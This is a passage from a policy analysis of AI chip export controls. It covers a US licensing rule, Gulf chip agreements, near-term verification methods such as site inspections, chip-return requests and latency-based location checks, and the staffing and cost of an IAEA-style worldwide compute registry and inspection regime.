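The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed that power. The bureau calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" on the chips themselves. According to Holland & Knight, the bureau also asserted that a 2023 control had always covered sales to data centers where a company from a D:5 country used more than half of the computing power,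 and it advised violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments "contestable". If companies follow the advice anyway, their disclosures will add to the agents' already heavy caseloads.

### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. In reviewing applications, the bureau will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

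Buyers based in the United States, or with a US parent, are exempt if the seller reports the sale by the first business day of the following month. The report must identify the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. It does not have to include serial numbers, so an officer who later visited a US company's data center in Malaysia would have to get them from the seller.

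Other buyers have lost the small-order exception. Under the framework, the Brazilian university that wanted 300 H100s would have needed only a certificate and a notice, but its supplier now needs a license for even a single server.

The table compares the rule's first-year workload with the framework's. For the five countries, it uses the average number of orders per country from the earlier worked estimate, 22 in the low case and about 230 in the high case. The other inputs are new assumptions.

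| Filing | November rule, low | November rule, high | Framework, low | Framework, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses for the five countries | 110 | 1,150 | – | – |
| Licenses for data centers with D:5 customers | 20 | 200 | – | – |
| **Cases to decide** | **130** | **1,350** | **320** | **4,310** |
| Monthly reports from 10 or 100 sellers | 120 | 1,200 | – | – |
| Self-disclosures and exemption reports | 20 | 200 | – | – |
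| **Papers to read** | **140** | **1,400** | **2,830** | **28,050** |

On these assumptions, the bureau would make between a third and two-fifths as many decisions as under the framework and handle a twentieth of the paperwork. At its 2025 pace, 1,350 extra applications would add about 16 days to the average wait after a year. The estimate could be too low because the five countries include some of the largest chip markets in Southeast Asia, and because it leaves out data centers that allied companies build there.

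The reduction comes from covering fewer countries. For each country covered, the new rule requires six to eight times as many decisions as the framework would have, because small orders need licenses too. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. If the list grew to 120 countries, the same inputs would produce 2,600 to 27,600 applications a year. The higher figure is about 90% of what the bureau processed in 2025.

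The bureau's staff also have to explain a rule that, according to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. When an exporter asks what a passage means, the licensing officer may have to ask the drafters in another department.

### Agreements with the Gulf states

The United States has tied large chip sales in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to partnerships with their governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 of Abu Dhabi and the Saudi state-backed Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At 54,000 TPP per chip, each company's allowance is about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the framework's three-year cap for a whole country.

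Both countries are in Country Group D:4, and Morrison Foerster report that the November rule restores the older license requirement for that group. Holland & Knight list the UAE separately, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. The bureau's summary lists only the other five countries, so exporters will want to check the text of the rule before relying on the exception. Preapproval would work much like the framework's validated end-user program for data centers, which the bureau abolished in the same rule.

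Under such agreements, the company guards the chips and reports on them, and the host government can help with access. The bureau has to decide whom to approve, read the reports and visit the sites. Each visit covers far more chips than under ordinary licensing, since 35,000 chips fit into fewer than 500 racks. The bureau's budget request for fiscal 2026 listed an officer in Dubai but none in Saudi Arabia.

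Checking who uses the chips is harder. The November threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 220 of the 35,000 chips, or 0.6 percent. G42 could have every server in place and still unknowingly rent that many chips to a Chinese company through an intermediary. G42 is developing what it calls an assurance framework to make the use of its computing power more transparent, as part of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. The evidence would still come from G42 itself, so the bureau would need a way to test it.

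The bureau's leverage also shrinks as the chips arrive. It can't easily recover 35,000 installed chips, but it can refuse the next order. That threat works only if US officials are willing to stop sales to a government they are courting. The bureau went 13 months without an Entity List addition during trade talks with China, which is a reason to doubt that officials would always be willing.

### Ten methods for the near term

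Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ten verification methods that could start within about a year. They looked for methods that use existing law and technology and need few additional officials, and rated how well each would work against state-linked buyers, commercial buyers hiding behind shell companies, and brokers set up to resell chips to forbidden customers.

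| Method | Who could do the work | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Exporters, auditors or the bureau | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | Auditors or the bureau | High | Dummy servers, high cost |
| Inspection by fixed video cameras | Auditors or the bureau | Medium | Faked video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Auditors or the bureau | Medium | Faked video |
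| Random requests to return a chip | Owners, with the bureau receiving chips | High | Replicas, swapped serial numbers |
| Location from response times | Chipmakers, exporters and owners | High | Rerouted traffic, hacked servers |
| Deeper customer checks | Exporters, auditors or screening platforms | Medium | Incomplete ownership data |
| Audits of customer checks | Auditors, with the bureau reviewing | Medium | Exporters omit customers |
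| Comparing declared use with line of business | Auditors | Low | Plausible front companies |
| Audits of computing power sold | Cloud providers | Medium | Customers split their use |

The paper's ratings reflect judgment rather than tests of the methods, and two of the high ratings look generous. The paper reserves "high" for methods that all three kinds of opponent would find hard to evade, and uses "medium" when a sophisticated opponent has a way around. But it also describes how the Super Micro defendants allegedly staged replica servers with copied serial-number stickers, while one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. It lists several ways to manipulate location signals too. By the paper's own definitions, both methods might deserve a medium.

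They concede that most of their methods depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or the owner. But they argue that a method can be worthwhile even if it can be evaded, because each one raises a smuggler's costs and those costs add up when the bureau combines methods. This argument is persuasive for small brokers but weaker for a state-backed buyer, which can easily afford a few fake servers.

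Most of the methods also need a record of which chips should be where. Regular reports from validated end users would have supplied part of that record, but the program no longer exists.

### Auditors and document checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security could accredit private auditors, who would inspect sites and review records at the companies' expense. No such system exists for export controls yet, although the bureau already relies on independent laboratories to test H200 chips bound for China. The bureau would still have to write the standards, approve the auditors and follow up on what they find.

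For a document check, an auditor traces a sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data center by comparing the license, purchase order and invoice with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of the reading on a new online platform. The bureau would have to build and run the platform, and its existing licensing systems already connect poorly.

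Chips often become hard to trace after the first sale. A few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, sell to a much larger network of small resellers around the world. The original seller isn't liable for what a reseller does unless it had knowledge of the diversion, and tracing the chips further would mean checking foreign companies' records. The paper therefore treats document checks mainly as a way to confirm that US companies and their subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers.

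Checking customers before a sale covers part of the gap, but it can't show what the buyer does later. In high-risk cases, exporters would collect the buyer's ownership structure, the names of its directors and main shareholders, its intended use and the addresses of its data centers. Commercial platforms would then search corporate records for links to companies on US restriction lists.

An auditor could confirm that the exporter made these checks, and software could compare the customer reports with licenses and export filings to find buyers nobody had reported on. But servers shipped between foreign countries leave no US export filing, so unless a license covered the sale, a missing report would look the same as no sale.

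An auditor paid by the exporter has a reason to find nothing wrong, because an exporter that fails an audit may hire someone else next year. The bureau could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and repeating some of their work. Suppose an auditor wrongly passes 10 of 100 sites. If bureau officers revisit five sites at random, they have about a 42 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If they revisit 20, the chance is about 90 percent. Those 20 visits would take one officer about seven weeks and give the bureau useful evidence about all 100 sites. An auditor that could lose its accreditation, and therefore all its clients, would have good reason to be careful.

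### Audits of computing power sold

Auditors can easily compare a customer's declared use with its line of business, since they can work mostly from public records. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips would stand out. But a smuggler can buy or set up a company whose business explains the demand, so Avellar and Grunewald rate this method low.

Cloud providers could also report how much computing each customer uses. They would calculate it by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed actually used and the number of seconds. For 700 H100s running at half their peak speed for 90 days, that comes to about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If ten providers each supplied that much to the same customer, the total would be 2.7 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of the framework's threshold for the most advanced AI models, but each provider would have a record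 of only its own tenth.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Of the ten methods, this one raises the strongest privacy objection, because a customer's usage can reveal its plans to competitors. A bureau that limited the reports to very large customers and collected only totals would learn how much computing a company used, but not what it computed. Smaller uses would also go unreported, and Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying ones, such as weapons development, may not need much computing power.

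### Video inspections and returned chips

Remote video would save officers the travel. In one version, fixed cameras watch the server room, each within view of another, and digitally sign the footage they send. In the other, an employee walks through the building with a camera while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code. The signatures and instructions make it harder to substitute recorded or AI-generated video, but staff could still show the auditor dummy servers.

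Nuclear inspectors have used remote cameras for decades, but inspections can miss secret sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency's heavy reliance on inspecting individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program, and it later began to draw on a broader range of information about each country. Even perfect video inspections of declared data centers would likewise miss any that smugglers kept secret.

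In a random return request, the bureau picks a chip's serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send the chip by courier to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Officials examine it and send it back. Because the bureau samples chips rather than sites, these requests can catch far more diverters than site visits do.

In the earlier example, companies held chips at 1,000 sites, the owners of 20 sites had sent theirs to China, and 100 random visits a year reached about two of the 20. Suppose each site should have 1,000 chips, for a total of one million, and the bureau requests 1,000 of them at random each year. Each of the 20 sites would have about a 63 percent chance of receiving at least one request it could not meet, so the bureau would catch 12 or 13 of them.

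A compliant data center would have to send in about one chip a year. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults, or 4 or 5 per 1,000, so one more would add little. Checking a suspected site would take more requests: for an 80 percent chance of finding a missing chip at a data center that has sold 5 percent of its chips, the bureau would need to make about 30. That is more than the 22 or 23 faulty chips a site with 5,000 would normally replace in a year.

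The weak point is the registry of owners and serial numbers, which the bureau would have to create and which would depend on foreign resellers' cooperation. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognize a replica or a swapped serial number. The proposal is to start in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A diverter who still controlled the chip could fly it from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur overnight and hand it to the courier there, but one who had sold it would struggle to get it back in time.

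### Location checks by response time

The chips can also provide evidence of where they are. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that lets them prove their identity. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with the key, and the server measures the delay.

A signal in ordinary optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to travel to the chip and back, so each millisecond of delay adds at most 100 kilometers to the chip's possible distance. If a server in Singapore receives the signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. The nearest part of China is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could cover only 1,500 kilometers each way in that time.

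A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the connection may be bad. An owner can also deliberately slow replies by sending them on a longer route. Avellar and Grunewald add that fast private cables can make a chip look closer than it is. This works if the server estimates location from normal internet delays, but not if it uses a strict limit like the one in the Singapore example. A strict limit, however, requires trusted servers close to every large data center. A capable opponent could also take over a server and fake the measurements.

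By the paper's estimate, the software would cost under $1 million to develop, and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. By the bureau's budget figures, that yearly cost would pay for about 4 to 19 officers abroad. Chipmakers would do most of the work and could easily afford it, according to the paper. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed it is developing the technology, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Nvidia calls its software opt-in, so smugglers could leave it off unless the bureau made it a condition of sale.

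The bureau would still have to deal with chips that stop responding to location checks. If 0.45 percent of chips failed and were replaced each year, a million registered chips would include about 4,500 that stopped responding because they had failed, along with many that owners had switched off. The failures alone would be more than twice the number of end-use checks the bureau made in 2025, so it couldn't visit each one. It could ask owners to report failures and send in the dead chips. Location checks also don't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, where much diversion could take place.

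Foreign buyers may distrust a feature that lets American companies contact their chips, even if the messages are empty. Chip designers can partly address this by giving the location software only a narrow connection to the rest of the chip. The data the software produces is also far less sensitive than a customer list. But buyers would have to trust the manufacturer that the connection is narrow, and some may prefer a chip without the feature.

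The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would make the Secretary of Commerce require location verification on exported AI chips, using methods that are feasible when it becomes law. The latest step recorded in Avellar and Grunewald's September paper was a unanimous vote in the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

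### License fees

Auditors and location software would shift much of the cost of checks to the companies that profit from chip exports. The bureau can't charge these companies directly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for submitting, processing or considering an application for a license or other authorization. That ban would also have covered applications from the framework's validated end users, the most expensive to review.

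Small fees could pay for more licensing staff. The 25 extra positions in the high estimate for the framework would cost about $8.5 million a year, which a $280 fee on each of the 30,500 applications processed in 2025 would cover. A $10 fee on each of the roughly 880,000 chips approved for China would raise slightly more, and small exporters of unrelated goods would not have to pay it.

Congress would have to lift the ban and also let the bureau keep the money, since federal agencies normally must send what they collect to the Treasury. The fines that Secretary Lutnick expects to cover the cost of new agents also go to the Treasury, as does the 25 percent tariff on H200s. This revenue may justify a larger budget, but the bureau can't spend it.

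An agency funded by fees has a reason to welcome sales. Even if the bureau charged the same for denials as for approvals, its income would fall if exporters stopped applying, perhaps because a new control was working. The State Department's office for arms exports charges companies an annual registration fee, which varies less with individual licensing decisions and would suit a market with a few large sellers.

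Private auditors would avoid the ban because companies would pay them directly. The bureau would still need money from Congress to accredit them and repeat some of their work. At the licensing office's average cost per position, ten people to do this would cost about $3.4 million a year, a little over two-fifths of the 2026 funding increase for everything outside enforcement.

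## What a worldwide compute regime would need

Any body that controlled AI chips worldwide would have to do much the same work as the Bureau of Industry and Security, whether it answered to one government or many. That work has five parts, and each needs its own data, legal powers and staff.

| Function | Data | Legal access | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register chips | Serial number, owner and site of each chip, updated after every resale, move and failure | A duty on manufacturers, resellers and owners in every country to report | Analysts and software engineers |
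| License sales | Who owns the buyer, who will rent the chips, how much room is left under any limit | Power over the sale, wherever it takes place | Licensing officers, with reviewers from defense and intelligence agencies |
| Inspect sites | Serial numbers that should be at the site | The host country's consent, or a treaty that gives it in advance | Inspectors based near the sites, and engineers |
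| Investigate diversion | Invoices, shipping records and bank records from several countries | Police powers, or help from police who have them | Agents, analysts and lawyers |
| Sanction violators | Evidence that can survive a challenge | Power to cut off supply, impose fines or prosecute | Few people, but leaders willing to act |

The other four functions rely on the registry, which the bureau has never had. The easiest place to start one is the factory. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometer generation, so officials could record each chip before anyone diverted it. Keeping the entries correct is harder. A reseller in Jakarta would have to report a sale only if Indonesian law or a license condition required it, and a single unreported sale would make the registry wrong.

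No single body is well placed to do all five jobs. The United States can punish a foreign data center severely by blocking its next chip order, but American officers can enter only with permission. An international agency could get a right of entry by treaty, but it would have no police and no chips to withhold. The most likely division is for an agency to register and inspect while national governments license, investigate and punish. Each side would depend on the other, and a government that ignored the agency's findings could make the inspections pointless.

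### Plans to track every chip

The best-known plan of this kind is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper calls for governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and to know where each one is.

Under the plan, sellers would apply for a license that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Companies with a good record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale and relocation. More enforcement officers, helped by tamper-evident cameras, would visit sites and check the chips against the declared inventory. Officials would also verify that owners had disposed of chips they declared broken or obsolete, rather than quietly reselling them.

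They propose to build this on existing agencies such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, and argue that governments could therefore introduce it quickly without holding up legitimate trade. That is optimistic, because although the bureau already has license forms and officers, it took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, and its systems don't track chips after the sale. The disposal checks alone would be a large new task. If the world had 15 million registered chips and they failed at the rate mentioned earlier, owners would report about 67,500 dead chips a year, or about 37 for every end-use check the bureau made in fiscal 2025. Manufacturers could confirm many of the failures when they took back chips under warranty, but officials would be relying on the sellers' word.

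Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how many officers the plan needs or what would entitle them to enter a foreign building. Their example is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid license and reroutes them to China. In the most similar real case, bureau agents inspected Megaspeed together with Singaporean officials, and they gained access because the two governments cooperated.

The plan's prospects also depend on whom it is meant to stop. Its nonproliferation measures are aimed mainly at terrorists and small pariah states. The three argue that China could come to share an interest in keeping chips from them, much as the United States wanted Russia to secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. Chinese officials would then guard the chips in China. A regime meant to keep chips away from China, as in the Singapore example, can't expect such help.

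Ansari is more cautious about technology. He rates 20 hardware-level methods of controlling AI computing on a four-step scale of readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Among the methods for verifying that a country or company is complying, he rates only physical inspection as "currently deployable". He adds that inspections take a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously.

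His scale measures technical readiness, so "deployable" means that nobody has to invent anything first. The rating is weak evidence that an agency has the inspectors it needs. He also cites a proposed set of standards for AI audits whose strictest level includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware. The proposal describes that level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

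The methods that could replace inspectors are further away. They include counters on the chip that measure how much computing it has done, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and switches that disable an unlicensed chip. Ansari relies on an estimate that on-chip controls need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers started at the beginning of 2027, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By his rough estimate, the small number of advanced chipmakers gives governments leverage that they could lose between about 2032 and 2036. Until the new hardware is common, any regime would have to rely mostly on people, documents and the simpler location checks.

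Ansari also describes two more ambitious international proposals. One, by Haydn Belfield, would create an International AI Agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, is a "Global Compute Pause Button" that combines a worldwide chip registry with caps and licenses that the chips enforce. In a related design from the research organization RAND, a chip whose license expired would run at 1 percent of its normal performance.

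Such a license would perform the fifth function automatically, with no agents and no 13-month gap in listings. But importing countries would have to accept that a foreign authority could switch off their data centers, and Ansari expects many to refuse. He also argues that governments can't make a chip impossible to tamper with, so they should aim for chips on which tampering leaves evidence. Inspectors would still have to look for that evidence.

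### What the IAEA has

Many of these proposals are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards department has for decades sent inspectors around the world to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

The IAEA does this on a modest budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39 percent of the agency's operating budget. The IAEA has put its safeguards staff at around 870, of whom about 275 are inspectors who travel regularly. It reports that they worked at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. In 2023, it reports, they carried out 3,136 verifications in the field, which took 14,302 days, or about 4.6 days each. Inspectors also verified 26,000 seals, and the agency maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras.

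The bureau's checks are much lighter. Its export control officers made about 147 each in fiscal 2025, which leaves about 1.7 working days per check, including travel, reports and their other duties. Dividing the same way gives about 11 verifications a year per IAEA inspector, although inspectors often work in teams. Roughly two colleagues at headquarters, in laboratories or in regional offices support each inspector. They plan visits, analyze samples and compare what inspectors found with what the country declared.

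The IAEA's right of entry comes from agreements with governments. By June 30, 2025, 191 countries had such an agreement in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A standard agreement covers what the country has declared. The agency needs an additional protocol for broader access to information and to other places, and 47 of the 191 countries had not brought one into force. A chip regime would need similarly broad access to find smuggled chips outside declared data centers.

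It also matters how early a regime learns of new facilities. The IAEA originally wanted design information on a new nuclear facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It now wants the information as soon as a government decides to build. The framework's 180-day notice for new data centers matched the earlier standard.

A legal right to inspect doesn't guarantee access, as Iran shows. Iran stopped applying its additional protocol in February 2021, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has had no access since then to the workshops that make and assemble Iran's centrifuges. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency signed an agreement in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran terminated it ten weeks later.

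In the months before the IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, inspectors had reached only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. A year earlier, the agency had estimated Iran's enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kilograms, but it could no longer say how much there was or where it was. Iran argued that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections impracticable. War is an extreme case, but the agency had already lost access to the workshops four years before the bombing.

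The IAEA can't punish a country that shuts it out. Its board found Iran in breach of its obligations on June 12, 2025, and the agency reports to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions if its members agree. A chip agency would be in the same position unless the countries that make the chips agreed to stop supplying violators.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Border guards can find some nuclear material with radiation detectors, but AI chips emit nothing that distinguishes them from other electronics, and a server with eight of them fits in an ordinary crate. Chips also change hands through distributors and small resellers, while governments and a few licensed companies hold most nuclear material.

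Each country keeps its own accounts of nuclear material and reports to the IAEA, which checks them, so the agency doesn't have to collect records from every owner. The agency still lists strengthening these national systems among its challenges for 2026 and 2027. For chips, most governments would first have to create a national office to keep such accounts. For this stage, Ansari suggests a looser model, borrowed from efforts against money laundering, in which countries adopt common standards and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty.

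Inspectors also learn less about use from locating chips than from locating uranium. An inspector who finds uranium sealed in a storage pond knows that nobody is using it elsewhere, but seeing a full rack of chips doesn't show who is renting them. Once a developer has trained a model, someone can also send copies of its weights over the internet without moving any chips.

In other ways chips are easier to regulate than uranium. Each one has a serial number, so an inspector can identify individual chips instead of measuring a quantity. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a buyer needs new ones every few years. A country that can enrich its own uranium does not depend on suppliers in this way.

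The comparison works best for large data centers, which are few, expensive and hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s needs more than 12 megawatts for the servers alone. Hendrycks and colleagues say that governments can easily detect undeclared data centers in satellite images, which is plausible for very large ones. But Ansari warns that AI training and work such as climate simulation can't be told apart by their power use, and that nobody has published an error rate for detecting training this way. Inspectors could therefore use images to decide where to go, but they would sometimes visit data centers without any AI chips.

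### How many inspectors would it take?

Suppose a regime inspects only sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 160 million TPP. No complete public list of these sites exists, so the table's site counts are assumptions. The high figure of 1,500 is the number of sites that 15 million H100-equivalents would fill if each site held exactly the minimum. Many sites are far larger, so 1,500 sites could hold a considerably bigger stock.

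The other inputs are based on the IAEA. Its quarterly visits to the Bushehr plant are the high case for frequency, and its average verification takes a little under five days. In 2022, the IAEA had 858 safeguards staff and spent 14,066 days in the field, with a regular safeguards budget of €152 million plus €26 million in extra contributions. That works out to about 51 field days per inspector and a cost of €12,700 per field day, which includes support staff.

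| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI data centers | 200 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Visits to each per year | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Inspector-days per visit | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Inspector-days per year** | **800** | **6,000** | **60,000** |
| Inspectors | 16 | 117 | 1,170 |
| All staff | 50 | 370 | 3,660 |
| Cost per year | €10 million | €76 million | €760 million |

In the low case, two inspectors spend two days at each site once a year, enough to check a sample of servers and some records. In the high case, five inspectors spend two days at each site every quarter. They could open machines, compare customer records and return often enough to notice a missing batch of chips before it had been gone for long. The high case would take more than four times as many inspectors as the IAEA has.

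At the bureau's pace of 147 checks per officer, the 1,000 visits in the middle case would take seven officers, but the table gives 117. The difference comes mostly from the depth of each visit and the limited share of the year that IAEA inspectors spend in the field. A government could advertise "worldwide inspections" with either number of officers, so the number of visits is a poor measure of a regime's quality.

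The inspections would cost little compared with the value of the chip trade. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly paid about $2.5 billion for servers equivalent to 141,000 H100s, or roughly $17,700 for each H100-equivalent. If manufacturers sold five million H100-equivalents a year worldwide at that price, sales would total about $89 billion. Five million is probably too low, since Nvidia and AMD asked to send 3.4 million chips to China alone in the six months to May 2026. At $1.20 to the euro, the inspections would cost about 0.01 percent of those sales in the low case, 0.1 percent in the middle case and 1 percent in the high case.

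The table covers only inspection. The regime would also need a registry, licensing officers and investigators. Even so, adding the bureau's entire $450 million request for fiscal 2027 to the high case gives about $1.4 billion, or 1.5 percent of the assumed sales.

### Does underfunding rule out a global regime?

A skeptic could argue from the bureau's record that a global regime can't work. The United States has a greater interest in these controls than any other country, but it had about 11 officers making checks abroad when the framework was due to start. The bureau lost a fifth of its staff soon afterwards, and smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips. On this view, if the United States won't pay to enforce its own rules, nobody will pay to enforce worldwide ones.

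One reply is that the sums are trivial for the industry. In the sizing example, a 1 percent levy on the assumed chip sales would cover almost the entire cost of the high case. But the bureau cannot charge application fees, so its money has to come from legislators, who gave it only part of the increase requested for 2026.

The IAEA's funding gives reason to doubt that governments would spend more on a more alarming subject, since they have underfunded even the prevention of nuclear proliferation. The agency's members agreed to keep its budget for 2026 and 2027 at the 2025 level, without adjusting it for inflation. The director general wrote in the same budget that the agency was safeguarding a record amount of nuclear material and expected rapid growth. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) again describes a rising workload and continuing budget constraints.

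A shortage of money has limited the IAEA's coverage, but the agency still makes about 3,000 verifications a year. An underfunded chip regime could likewise catch some diversion and deter companies with a lot to lose. The skeptic's evidence supports a prediction about how well governments will fund the regime, but it doesn't show that the regime cannot work.

More money also wouldn't fix everything that went wrong at the bureau. The halt in Entity List additions, for example, had little to do with staffing. The leaders' reluctance to act and the difficulty of getting into foreign sites are stronger grounds for skepticism, because a bigger budget wouldn't fix either problem.

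Another reply is that a regime could save effort by tracking only the largest sites. The IAEA similarly concentrates on material from which a country could readily make a weapon and minimizes checks on the rest. When it revised its plans for 45 countries this way, it stayed within its existing resources, and the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of those countries.

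The agency has also learned that exemptions can go too far. Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which reduces their obligations. The original version suspended the agency's right to inspect and the country's duty to give it an initial report on all nuclear material. The IAEA's board approved a revised version in 2005, but 13 countries still had the old one in June 2025, and the agency says it can no longer draw any conclusion about them. A chip regime could safely skip routine visits to small sites, but it should keep the right to visit them and ask for their records.

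Tracking the largest sites would work well against some smuggling. If the buyer in the Super Micro case had installed the servers for its own use, it would have had a very large data center, and officials could have asked where it was. Smugglers could respond by splitting such an order among 15 companies, each buying just under 10,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's estimates, most dealers may already sell fewer chips than that in a year. Two large cases account for most of the chips in known allegations, but prosecutors and reporters are also most likely to find large cases.

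Whether smaller sites matter depends on the regime's purpose. If governments want to know who can train the most advanced models, monitoring large sites probably covers most of the risk for now. Ansari notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers scattered across continents, although it isn't clear that this approach can keep up with leading developers. If governments want to keep chips from terrorists, as Hendrycks and his co-authors do, a few hundred chips could matter, and a threshold of 10,000 would miss them.

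Lowering the threshold to 1,000 H100s would raise the possible number of sites from 1,500 to 15,000. Sending two inspectors to each site for one day a year would then take 30,000 inspector-days, or about 590 inspectors, and cost roughly €380 million. The industry could afford that as well. Finding the sites would be harder, because servers holding 1,000 H100s need only about 1.25 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary warehouse.
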